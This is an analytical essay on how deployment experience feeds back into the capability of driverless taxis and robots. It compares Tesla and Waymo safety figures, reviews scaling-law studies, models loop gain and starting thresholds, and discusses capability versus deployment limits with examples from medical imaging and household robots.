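Comparing how often the two companies' cars crash without a driver would avoid some of these problems. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported Electrek's estimate that Tesla's taxis had 14 crashes in their first 800,000 or so paid miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. That is nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

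This comparison is unfair to Tesla. One of the 14 crashes involved a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, and another involved a bus and a stationary Tesla. Companies must report even minor contact that causes damage, but human drivers don't report about 60% of their property-damage crashes to the police, according to an NHTSA estimate that Waymo cites. For many of these miles, a person in the car was monitoring the software, so they don't show how well it drives alone.

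Tesla's claim of zero notable incidents in 380,000 driverless miles is also weak evidence, even if "notable" includes every injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the parts of Austin it serves are involved in 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Taxis that were only as safe as those drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and would have a 29% chance of having none.

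Six million miles is enough for a much more informative comparison. At the human rate for Austin, Tesla's taxis would have been in about 20 injury crashes by 24 November, and at Waymo's rate there, 0.52 per million miles, about three. These are rough benchmarks because Tesla's zones and routes differ from Waymo's. Waymo also produced its comparison itself and left out freeways, but it used crash reports that outsiders can check. Tesla has now published a first safety report on its taxis, with driverless mileage for individual cities, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). It has been less open about FSD in customers' cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, told TPR that outsiders can't verify Tesla's claim that FSD is up to nine times safer than human driving.

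### What two companies can show

The two fleets are good evidence that raw mileage predicts driverless capability poorly. In the summer of 2026, Tesla had dozens of times as many miles as Waymo but about one seven-hundredth as much driverless driving. Permits and caution probably explain some of that difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because Tesla wanted to expand and Texas and Florida let it run driverless cars.

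Tesla and Waymo differ in their sensors, computers, maps and attitudes to risk, and Waymo's project had a long head start. With so many differences and only two companies, nobody can say how much each difference contributes, so the comparison doesn't show that data matters little. Tesla's software might be far worse without its billions of supervised miles. Tesla could check by training the same network on a tenth of its recordings and comparing the results, but it has not published such a test.

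The July figures also understate Tesla's progress. Its driverless total has since doubled about once a month, from 380,000 miles to more than 6 million. Waymo took about two and a half years to get from 1 million to 127 million, an average of one doubling every four or five months. By mid-November Tesla had 1,507 cars on Texas's register of automated vehicles, including hundreds of Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo had 1,321, though Teslarati notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. In the same month Tesla nearly doubled its Miami zone to about 59 square miles, adding the downtown area.

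Kothari also compares Tesla's growth with Waymo's first 10 million miles, which took ten years. This makes Tesla look better than it should, because most of those early Waymo miles had a test driver in the car, and Tesla had already accumulated billions of supervised miles when its taxi service began.

Tesla's supporters, like Wayve, argue that the software can work in a new city with little preparation, so Tesla's growth depends mainly on how fast it can build cars. The recent expansion is consistent with this argument, but a company can also raise its driverless mileage by removing monitors and adding cars, without improving the software. Tesla was doing both while it introduced parts of v15, so the mileage alone can't show how much the software has improved.

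Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Taken literally, this already looks too strong, because Tesla's taxis run on a version of FSD and have driven millions of miles without a monitor. Waymo's more careful claim is that a system cannot mature safely this way. Whether that is true depends on crash rates at a scale Tesla hasn't reached.

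Waymo remains much larger. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. It drives 6 million miles in about a week and a half. Nearly half of its recent miles in California were driven without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty cars still encounter cyclists and closed lanes, but their trips provide no data on where riders want to get out. Waymo's cars are also staying off freeways for now because of the construction-zone failures.

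If Tesla's daily driverless mileage keeps doubling about every month, it will match Waymo's in the spring of 2027. Such growth rarely lasts, and a serious crash or a regulator could end it sooner. But if Tesla reached that mileage with as few injuries per mile as Waymo, it would have done so after far fewer driverless miles, and supervised experience would look like a much better substitute for driverless experience than Waymo says.

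## Diminishing returns, thresholds and self-sustaining loops

A fleet that doubles its mileage probably won't halve its failures. Most of the new recordings resemble old ones, so each extra mile tends to improve the software less than earlier miles did. A deployment loop can still speed up if better software attracts enough extra use to make up for the smaller gain per mile.

### What an extra hour of driving buys

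In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network at the chipmaker Nvidia on ten sets of recorded human driving, which doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192. The network uses a camera image to predict the path the driver took over the next three seconds. With 4,096 hours of training data, its prediction of where the car would end up was off by an average of 0.936 metres. Doubling the data to 8,192 hours reduced the average error to 0.912 metres, an improvement of only 2.6%.

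They fitted a curve in which the error falls toward a floor as the data grow, and the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to the hours of driving raised to the power of about −0.4. By this curve, another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000 hours, or 31 years of driving day and night. Even unlimited data would cut the error by only about 7%, which would bring it down to the floor.

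But that floor depends on the network. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. If a company's cars have stopped improving, a larger model may therefore help more than adding cars to the fleet.

Waymo's own study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used far more data, covering 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes to predict, from the positions and movements of nearby road users, how eight of them would move over the next 11 seconds. The prediction error fell steadily as training compute increased, and it too seemed to approach a floor. The researchers suspect this comes mainly from the limits of their dataset and the simplified way they describe each scene.

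The Waymo study doesn't isolate the value of data, because the models and the data grew along with the computing power. The best way to use ten times as much computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed many more training examples. Baniodeh and colleagues think driving models may need more examples because so much driving is uneventful. In the Nvidia recordings, the car was just keeping to its lane 91.8% of the time.

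Both studies measure errors in prediction or planning, not crashes on real roads, and better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving. Naumann and colleagues also had their networks drive on simulated highways with little traffic. The distance the networks covered before leaving the road levelled off at about a kilometre after 256 hours of training data, which the team attributes partly to compounding error.

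*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) found a similar plateau. The performance of a policy that learned by copying human drivers levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A policy that practised in a simulator on at most 10,000 scenes had far fewer collisions. In near-collisions, the policies often detected the dangerous vehicle too late, even when their overall scores were good.

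Waymo's models did keep improving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a 30-second simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or less of its route than the human driver had. A model that predicts human driving better will almost automatically come closer to the human's progress, so fewer failures don't necessarily mean fewer collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed such improvements because they compared models of different designs. That can't explain the Nvidia plateau, which appeared when the same network trained on more data. Unlike Waymo's models, the Nvidia network had to interpret simulated camera images, but altering the training images to resemble them didn't remove the plateau.

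Neither study covers the data that a deployment loop produces. Baniodeh and colleagues deliberately left out every mile that Waymo's software had driven, so their results show the value of more human demonstrations. Data from the software's own driving (on-policy data) might be worth more per mile because it shows the software's mistakes. Its returns probably diminish too, but these studies can't show how fast.

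### From experience to failures

Suppose that a system's failure rate follows the same sort of curve, but without a floor:

E = a × D^(−α)

Here E is the number of failures per mile, D is cumulative experience, and α determines how quickly failures fall as experience grows. The constant a sets the overall level of failure, which is lower for an easier task or a better-designed system. To cut E to a tenth, a company has to multiply D by 10^(1/α), which is about 316 if α is 0.4.

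| α | Experience needed to halve failures | Experience needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,154 times |

An α of 0.4 is only a plausible example. Naumann and colleagues found exponents close to it, but for prediction error rather than failures on the road, and only for the part of that error above the floor. Because of the floor, their curve would never allow a tenfold cut in prediction error. By the table's figures, a company that expects an α of 0.5 and gets 0.3 will need about 20 times as much experience as it planned for.

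Returns could diminish this fast simply because rare hazards come in many kinds. For example, there might be ten kinds of hazard that each turn up once every 100,000 miles, 40 kinds that each turn up once every million miles, 160 that each turn up once every 10 million, and so on. The cars fail at each kind until the company has seen it once and fixed the problem. At first, the ten most common kinds cause 100 failures per million miles, the next 40 kinds cause 40, the next 160 cause 16, and all the kinds together, including the rarer ones, cause about 167.

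After a few hundred thousand miles, the company has dealt with nearly all of the most common hazards, and the total is down to about 67. It then needs roughly ten times as many miles to deal with the next 40 kinds, which brings the total down to about 27. Each tenfold increase in experience removes 60% of the remaining failures, as the formula gives for α = 0.4.

Failures the company can learn from also become rarer. These cars fail about once every 6,000 miles at the start, but only once every 37,500 miles after the company has fixed the 50 most common hazards. A growing fleet may still find as many new hazards each month as before, but it has to drive many more miles to find them.

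If there were no more kinds of rare hazards than common ones, α would be close to 1 and experience would be far more valuable. So α depends partly on how varied the work is, and it might be lower for a household robot than for a taxi. A company can also get more from the same miles by choosing which data to train on. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier driving research in which adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding random ones.

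### How strong a loop has to be

In a deployment loop, fewer failures also lead to more use. A small model, which is purely an illustration and comes from none of these studies, shows how strong that effect has to be. Suppose that use is proportional to E^(−β), where β measures how strongly users respond to better performance. If β is 1, halving the failure rate doubles use, and if β is 2, it quadruples use. Because E itself depends on D, the rate at which the fleet gains experience is

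dD/dt ∝ D^(αβ)

The exponent αβ is the loop gain. If it is 0.8, 1% more experience makes further experience arrive 0.8% faster. In the table, α is 0.4, and each fleet starts at a pace that would double its experience in the first year if use stayed constant.

| Loop gain (αβ) | Effect on use when failures halve | Growth of experience | Years to reach 316 times the starting experience |
|---|---|---|---|
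| 0 | none | steady | 315 |
| 0.4 | 2 times | polynomial | 51 |
| 0.8 | 4 times | polynomial | 11 |
| 1 | 5.7 times | exponential | 5.8 |
| 1.2 | 8 times | faster than exponential | 3.4 |

With a gain below 1, use keeps rising, but each doubling of experience takes longer than the one before. At a gain of 1, the doublings come at regular intervals. Above 1, they come increasingly fast, and a fleet with a gain of 1.2 would have infinite experience after five years, though the company would run out of customers or machines before then.

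When α is 0.4, a gain of 1 requires use to rise almost sixfold every time the failure rate halves. That could happen for a while, for example when a regulator opens a whole city to a car that has just become safe enough, but it seems very unlikely to continue. Few riders could tell a taxi that has an accident every 10 million miles from one that has an accident every 20 million, so β would probably fall as the cars improved.

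β is also hard to measure, because use grows for other reasons too. A company can buy more cars, cut its fares or win a permit without any change in its software. If it grows quickly for those reasons, its experience grows quickly as well, even though the loop gain may be small.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy in which doing a task produces data that helps to automate it. The results depend heavily on the supply of machines, or capital. If capital is fixed, automation may be quick at first but is always slow in the end, and people keep doing a small and slowly shrinking share of the tasks. If the economy can keep building more capital, the same loop leads to explosive growth. The model assumes that data never lose value, which helps the loop to keep going.

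In practice, experience loses value as cities rebuild their streets, companies fit new cameras, and people change how they behave around driverless cars. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models competition between AI companies that learn from their users, assumes that each company loses a fixed fraction of its useful data per unit of time. If the fleets in the table lost 20% of the value of their experience each year, the one with a gain of 0.4 would level off at about 15 times its starting experience and never reach 316 times.

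### The starting threshold

All this assumes that somebody is already using the system, but users will not adopt it until its performance reaches a starting threshold. Suppose a driverless taxi has to fail a tenth as often as it does now before a city will let it carry passengers. Its maker has 1 million miles of experience and, with α at 0.4, needs 316 million. A test fleet that drives 5 million miles a year would take 63 years to make up the difference. A fleet of customers' cars that drives 1 billion supervised miles a year would take about four months, if its miles are equally useful.

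If the taxi only had to halve its failures, the maker would need 4.7 million more miles, which the same test fleet could drive in a year. So two companies with similar software may have very different prospects if one is just below the threshold and the other is well below it.

Supervised miles are unlikely to be as useful as test miles, since owners cut many mistakes short by taking over and do much of their driving on easy roads. If each supervised mile were worth a hundredth of a test mile, the customer fleet would take 32 years instead of four months. Baniodeh and colleagues measured a similar ratio for miles observed from other road users. When they trained models only on how those road users moved, ten observed miles reduced the error in predicting the Waymo car's path as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Measuring such a ratio between supervised and driverless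 miles would settle much of the argument between Tesla and Waymo.

But there may be no single exchange rate. Supervised miles could be excellent for learning about cyclists but useless for learning how a car with nobody in it should deal with a police officer at its window. If supervised driving couldn't help with a fifth of the taxi's failures, no number of supervised miles could cut the total by more than a factor of five. The customer fleet would improve quickly for a few weeks or months and then stall above the failure rate the city requires.

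*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes a similar trap in ordinary business. In the model, each firm tries to match its methods to a moving target, such as what customers want. A closer match makes for a better product, and every sale gives the firm a little more data about where the target is. A firm with little data makes a poor product, so it earns little, produces little and gathers little new data. If it gets past this stage, it makes a better product, sells more and gathers data faster.

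The firm's knowledge therefore grows along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth slows in the end partly because prediction errors can't fall below zero and some events are unpredictable however much data a firm has. More precise knowledge also goes out of date faster. In a simple case of the formula, a firm that loses 9% of its knowledge each period would lose 50% if it knew ten times as much.

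The early acceleration appears only under certain conditions, including a high enough price for the product and a low enough cost of expanding the firm's use of data. Otherwise, each piece of data is worth less than the one before from the start. The model therefore shows that a data poverty trap is possible, but not that any particular industry has one.

Farboodi and Veldkamp also show that a newcomer whose product is bad enough must make a loss before it can make a profit. They compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. Such a firm is paying for data by selling at a loss. It can also buy data from other firms to grow faster, much as Wayve trains on recordings from other companies' fleets.

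The problem is harder for driverless taxi companies. The newcomer in the model can sell a poor product cheaply and learn from the sales, but a taxi company can't offer half-price rides in a car that often hits cyclists, because the cyclists haven't agreed to the risk. Below the threshold, the company gets no driverless experience from customers.

### How much a lead is worth

A loop that is hard to start might also protect whoever starts it first. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) shows that the size of this protection depends partly on the shape of the learning curve. Fast-diminishing returns help the company that is behind. With α at 0.4, a company with twice its rival's experience has a failure rate only 24% lower, and riders might well prefer the rival if it were a little cheaper. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a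 Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes Hagiu as writing that "this thinking is usually wrong" about many executives' belief that more customers bring more data until the leader drives everyone else out.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, where a company pools data from all its customers, from learning within a single user's history. Driverless taxis mostly learn across users. A household robot would do both, because it could use data from every home to learn how to pick up a plate, and data from one family's home to learn where that family keeps its plates. A family that switched to a rival's robot would lose what the old one had learned about its home, even if the rival's was equally good on average. Learning within a user's history therefore makes customers easier to keep, but it doesn't help a company get its first ones.

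In an earlier version of their paper, Hagiu and Wright contrasted learning from customers' data with the learning by doing that Arrow studied, which makes the next product cheaper to build. Learning from customers' data mainly makes the product more valuable, and it can improve products people already use. A car owner may therefore put up with weak software for a while because they expect it to improve, which slightly lowers the starting threshold.

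### Ways to start a loop

The most direct way to cross the threshold is to pay for the experience. A company that wanted the missing 315 million miles in five years would need about 2,100 test drivers, each driving 30,000 miles a year. Alphabet did this on a smaller scale when it funded Waymo's first 10 million miles. Few companies have an owner willing to wait that long, and the cost rises steeply with the size of the gap.

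Human supervision lets customers use the system before it is good enough to work alone. A car that makes a serious mistake every few hundred miles would be unacceptable as a driverless taxi, but it can be worth having on a long motorway journey if its owner is watching. The company still has to cross the threshold for driverless use later, though, and the data it has gathered by then may have the gaps described above.

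Remote operation works best for machines that can safely stop and wait. One person can look after many of them, because each needs help only occasionally. A warehouse robot that can't tell where a parcel ends can pause while somebody looks at the picture and answers. A car at 60 mph can't safely pause like this, so remote help lowers the threshold much less for sudden hazards than for confusing ones. San Francisco's power cut showed that the company also needs enough staff for the busiest hour, not just an average one.

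Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends narrow tasks and conventional engineering. In his 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that large vision-language models train on. The largest robot dataset reported by then amounted to about one year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

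He doubts that other sources can fill the gap. Simulators work well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover the exact movements of people's hands and fingers from it. The remaining source is robots doing real work. A million of them working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in about five weeks, but nobody will buy that many general-purpose robots until they work.

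The figure of 100,000 years assumes that companies keep collecting data at the same rate, which Goldberg doesn't expect. If the amount collected doubled every year, they would close the gap in about 17 years. Robots might also need less data than language models did, since they can start from models already trained to recognize objects and interpret instructions, or they might need more if each kind of gripper required its own training data. The estimate is best read as a measure of how little robot data existed in 2025, not as a forecast.

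Goldberg's solution is to start with jobs where the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly don't. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. In four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of robot data, or about seven seconds per parcel. He says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. If that means three times, they fail on about 0.6% of parcels. A taxi that failed on that share of its turns would be disastrous. Parcel sorting has a lower starting threshold largely because a person can usually just pick up a dropped parcel.

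Conventional engineering reduces how much a robot has to learn. Engineers can use geometry to calculate which joint angles will bring a gripper to a given point, so the robot doesn't have to learn this from thousands of examples. They can also test each part separately and replace it when a better one is available. In the formula, good engineering lowers a. With α at 0.4, halving a has the same effect as multiplying experience by 5.7, which matters most to a company with very little experience. Goldberg says he has been told that Waymo also combines learned models with conventional methods.

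He accepts that systems which learn almost everything from data will win in the end, and his argument is about how to reach that point sooner. He also has a financial interest in the argument, because Ambi sells the kind of machine he recommends.

*The age of empiricism in Physical AI* gives a reason to doubt that narrow tasks are the right place to start. It argues that language and vision research were also once collections of separate problems, until models trained on broad data brought them together. Translation, question answering and summarising no longer need separate systems, but robotics is still divided into many specialities, each with its own methods. On this view, a company that engineers a parcel sorter and then a parcel stacker may be repeating the mistake of building a separate program for each language task, and would do better to collect varied data for one general model,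 even if that model is not good enough to sell for several years.

This is a strong objection if experience from one job is of little use in the next. Goldberg says that Ambi's sorting data helped the company move on to stacking, which he calls a very different skill, but he doesn't give figures for how much it helped. In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, if the data from a few tasks mostly help those same tasks, automation advances quickly there but takes a long time to reach the rest of the economy. Parcel machines could similarly become nearly perfect while household robots still had almost no data to learn from.

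The objection is weaker when it comes to cost. People had already put text and images on the internet for other reasons by the time researchers needed them. Robot data doesn't exist until somebody runs a robot, so a company that skips the narrow jobs has to pay for all of it. The best-funded companies may be able to do that. Others will probably have to collect data through paid work, one job at a time, and can reduce the risk of getting stuck by choosing jobs that use the same arms, cameras and models as the ones they hope to do next.

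## Is the choice between a capability limit and a deployment limit ill-posed?

A household robot that breaks too many plates will attract few customers, and without customers its maker will struggle to collect the experience needed to improve it. If an investor asks whether the robot's limited capability or its limited deployment is holding the company back, either answer seems to leave out half the problem, so the question may seem ill-posed.

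The case for that reply has five steps:

1. What a system can do today depends partly on how much people have used it.
2. How much people have used it depended on what it could do at the time, and on other barriers such as rules, cost and trust.
3. So a shortfall in capability helps to cause a shortfall in deployment, and a shortfall in deployment helps to cause one in capability.
4. Anyone who asks which of them is holding a field back assumes that each is responsible for a separate share of the problem.
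5. Causes that are tangled together in this way have no separate shares, so the question has no answer.

If the argument works, it is pointless to sort fields of work into those that lack good enough machines and those that lack permission or customers for them. The argument's first three steps are roughly right, but the fourth is mostly wrong.

### How far each depends on the other

How much a system's capability depends on past deployment varies by job, and in the bakery it depends very little. Simulators and test drivers can replace some driverless miles, whatever Waymo says about them, and the 96 robots got better at packing phones without any customers. The better such substitutes become, the less a ban or a shortage of buyers damages a system's capability.

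Deployment depends on both capability and outside barriers, but buyers can only respond to the capability they think a system has. The medical-software company Epic had a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that the model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the doctor's own diagnosis.

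Cost is also hard to separate from capability. Brookings points out that developers could reach almost any level of performance at some price. A baker who can't find a suitable vision system may complain that the affordable ones aren't accurate enough or that the accurate ones cost too much, but both complaints describe the same gap. A particular system does have a definite accuracy and price at any one time, but the same research could improve either, so it may not matter which the baker blames.

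Shortfalls in capability and deployment do cause each other, but only over time. Waymo's software in 2026 reflects the driving its cars did in 2025, which depended on the software of 2024. At any one time, an engineer can still take the current software and rules as given and ask what is preventing wider deployment.

### Bricks, mortar and rectangles

The claim that interacting causes have no separate shares of an effect comes from a dispute about genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) criticised researchers who tried to work out how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. When two bricklayers put up a wall together, he wrote, we can count each man's bricks to see how much of it he built. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick can't tell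 us who did more.

The area of a rectangle is another common example, though not one from Lewontin's paper. A plot 3 metres wide and 4 metres long covers 12 square metres, and nobody can say how many of the 12 are due to the length. Comparing it with a larger plot, 5 metres wide and 6 metres long, doesn't help much, because the contribution of the extra length depends on the order of the changes. If the owner of the small plot lengthens it first, the extra length adds 6 of the 18 additional square metres, but if she widens it first, the extra length adds 10.

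Geneticists usually avoid the question about totals by asking about differences. They measure the proportion of a trait's variation across a population that goes with differences in genes, and call it heritability. Lewontin objected that the result applies only to the population measured, because it depends on which genes and environments are common there. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment changes. Otherwise, he noted, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. More than thirty years later, Northcott extended this criticism and agreed that the analysis of variation is a poor way to measure how strong a cause is.

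Comparisons between driverless fleets are local in the same way. Someone who compared Tesla's driverless mileage in Texas with its mileage in California, where it must use a safety driver, would conclude that rules matter most. Someone who compared Tesla with Waymo inside Texas, where both face the same rules, would attribute the whole difference to the companies. In a state that banned driverless cars outright, the law would explain none of the differences between companies, even though it stopped all of them from running driverless cars.

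Lewontin accepted that people can sometimes separate causes. Assigning shares makes sense when the effects simply add up, as with the two bricklayers. He also thought it was worth finding out whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary genes interacting with the environment, since the treatments might differ. The driverless lorries that had nobody to put out warning devices are a similar case. One identifiable rule blocked them for reasons unrelated to the quality of their driving, and an exemption solved the problem.

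### Changing one thing at a time

If a plot is 2 metres wide and 50 metres long, there is no way to say how much of its area is due to its width. But an extra metre of width would add 50 square metres, while an extra metre of length would add only 2, so width is the limit in the ordinary sense. People who ask whether capability or deployment limits a field usually want to know which of the two would, if improved, help more. They can answer that without assigning each a separate share of the result, so the argument is wrong that their question assumes such shares.

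Philosophers have worked out what such a question means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as means of changing their effects, including James Woodward's. On accounts like his, saying that one thing causes another means roughly that the right kind of change in the first would change the second. Woodward calls this kind of change an intervention, and it must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause.

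If cities give driverless-car permits to the companies with the best software, comparing companies with and without permits will exaggerate how much a permit increases the number of passengers a company carries. The companies with permits will carry more passengers partly because their cars are better.

The encyclopedia also describes a drug trial in which patients recover because they believe in the treatment, although the drug does nothing. A permit could work partly like this if passengers take it as proof that a car is safe. A city that wanted to know the effect of its rules alone would have to separate the effect of letting the cars in from the effect of appearing to endorse them.

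Under this reply, the investor's question is well-posed, but only if the investor says what would change, what would stay the same, and how long everyone would wait before looking at the result.

### Three experiments on a taxi company

Three thought experiments show how much those details matter. In the first, the software does not change and every outside barrier disappears. In the second, the barriers remain but the developer gets unlimited field data. In the third, the barriers disappear and the software keeps improving for five years.

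In an example with invented numbers, a young driverless taxi company has 1 million miles of experience and can build as many cars as it needs. It has enough passengers for 150 cars, but the city limits it to 100. Each car drives 50,000 miles a year. As in the earlier model of a deployment loop, failures are proportional to experience raised to the power of −0.4, and halving failures doubles the number of cars passengers will fill.

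| Experiment | Cars in service at once | Cars after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Freeze the software, lift the limit | 150 | 150 |
| Keep the limit, supply unlimited data | 100 | 100 |
| Lift the limit, keep improving the software | 150 | about 1,230 |

Lifting the city's limit while the software is frozen adds only 50 cars, which suggests that the limit hardly matters. Lifting it and waiting five years while the software improves suggests that the limit severely restricts the company. Both results are correct. They differ because the extra cars gather experience, which cuts failures to about an eighth of their original rate and brings in more passengers.

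In this example, lifting the limit and improving the software together add about 1,130 cars. None would be added if the limit stayed, so lifting it seems to account for all of them. But without better software, lifting the limit would add only 50, so the software seems to account for 96% of them. These shares add up to 196%, as Lewontin would have expected.

The answer also changes over time, because an unchanged deployment limit can go from nearly harmless to the main obstacle. Even under the limit, 100 cars drive 25 million miles in five years, which cuts failures by nearly three-quarters and raises demand to about 550 cars. If the city then lifted the limit and the company froze its software, the fleet could immediately grow by 450 cars, compared with 50 at the start.

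A company below the starting threshold would get the opposite results. If its cars are too unreliable for anyone to ride in, lifting every outside barrier achieves nothing, and neither does waiting five years, because the loop never starts. Unlimited data might be enough to make the cars usable. For this company, capability is the limit over both periods, even though deployment would normally supply the data.

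Some real estimates come close to these experiments. Brookings estimates that the share of vision work worth automating would rise from 23% to as much as 88% if suppliers sold the same technology across whole industries at competitive prices. The systems would be equally accurate in both cases, so this is an estimate of the effect of removing a barrier while the technology stays the same.

A technology can become more useful even if it doesn't change, though. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electric power, whose benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around electricity, which they could learn to do only by trying. A driverless taxi with unchanging software might likewise be more useful in a city that had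 learned where to put pick-up bays.

"Unlimited field data" also needs a definition. A huge library of recordings from today's cars would lose some of its value as soon as the software improved, because better cars get into different situations. The developer would need new recordings from each version, including some of people who had become used to it, and in practice only deployment could supply those. This makes the experiment much harder to check, but it still has a clear meaning, just as it makes sense to say that the moon causes the tides although nobody can move the moon.

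### Medical software that stays the same

Medical imaging shows what happens when use can't improve a system. Regulation and privacy can interrupt its deployment loop in ways that could also affect robots, although imaging isn't strictly a physical domain, because software that marks suspicious spots on a scan doesn't move anything.

Suppose a thousand hospitals use a program to find small growths in the lungs. The regulator has approved one version, which never changes, and the hospitals send no scans back to the developer. After ten million patients, the program is as good as it was on the first day. The usual distinction between a capability limit and a deployment limit works well here. If doctors ignore the program because it misses too many growths, the developer needs to improve it with data from elsewhere. A better version may not help if the program is already accurate but nobody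 will pay hospitals to use it.

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to such a device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains how a company can avoid a new application with a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, so the FDA reviews the future changes before the device goes on sale.

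The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The company can then make those changes without a new application for each one. For the lung program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as the new version still finds as many growths in a fixed set of test scans.

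A plan alone wouldn't restart the loop, because the developer would still have no scans from the hospitals. If it had the scans but no plan, it could train a better version, but patients wouldn't benefit until the FDA approved that version. With both, the program could improve through use, but only in ways the developer had foreseen. This restriction matters because much of the value of deployment comes from revealing problems that nobody foresaw. A developer that discovered a new kind of error might have to apply again before correcting it.

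The program also shows that "lift every outside barrier" can mean two things. It can mean removing only the barriers to use, such as a hospital's inability to get paid, or also removing the barriers to learning, such as the rule against unapproved changes, which doesn't prevent use but stops it from leading to improvement. If an experimenter removed only the barriers to use, more hospitals would have the same program five years later, whereas if she also removed the barriers to learning, they might have a much better one.

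### A ban that depends on the cars

After Waymo's closed-lane incidents, California banned the company's cars from freeways until it could demonstrate effective corrections. The morning after the ban began, the ban kept passengers from taking the freeway. If the state had lifted it overnight, the cars could have gone back with the same software.

Waymo's cars might not have returned to freeways even if the ban had been lifted, though. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other US markets, where California's regulator had no power over it. This suggests that its own doubts about the software, or fear of another incident, would have kept the cars off freeways for a while. The comparison is imperfect because the ban itself may have made Waymo more cautious everywhere. And if the cars had returned at once, they would probably have entered more closed lanes, so lifting the ban would have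 restored freeway driving without making it reliable.

It is also unclear what keeping the barriers would mean here. Suppose Waymo received unlimited recordings of freeway construction zones and used them to correct the fault. Nothing changes for passengers if the ban itself stays, but if only the rule behind it stays, the state lets the cars back once Waymo demonstrates the correction. Over a year or more, keeping the rule makes more sense because regulators respond to evidence. The limit is then mainly one of capability, even though the immediate obstacle is legal.

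The distinction between a capability limit and a deployment limit holds for the freeway ban at a given moment but becomes less clear over time. Poor performance led to the ban, but the ban also prevents driverless freeway driving that could improve performance. How much this slows improvement depends on how well simulation and supervised driving can replace those lost miles.

### A household robot with remote help

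The distinction is weakest where people fill the gaps in what a machine can do. Suppose a company rents out household robots that work alone 80% of the time. The rest of the time, a remote operator looks through the cameras and steers the arms. It is hard to say whether these robots are capable of housework, because they can't do it on their own but already can with their operators' help.

Such an arrangement is plausible because people are good at operating robots. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes that people can do useful work with existing robots after very little training. He concludes that robotics fundamentally lacks good learning algorithms rather than hardware or data. Since nobody has an algorithm that learns like a person, developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

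If an operator earns $20 an hour and is always busy, she can serve five of these robots when each needs help 20% of the time, which adds $4 to the cost of each hour a robot works. If the robots improve until they need help only 10% of the time, she can serve ten and the added cost falls to $2. In practice both figures would be higher, because many families want their dishes done at the same time and the company would need spare operators. The lower cost could still let the company cut its price, rent to more homes and collect more corrections from its operators. The robots would therefore spread gradually as they improve, rather than starting to spread once they become good enough.

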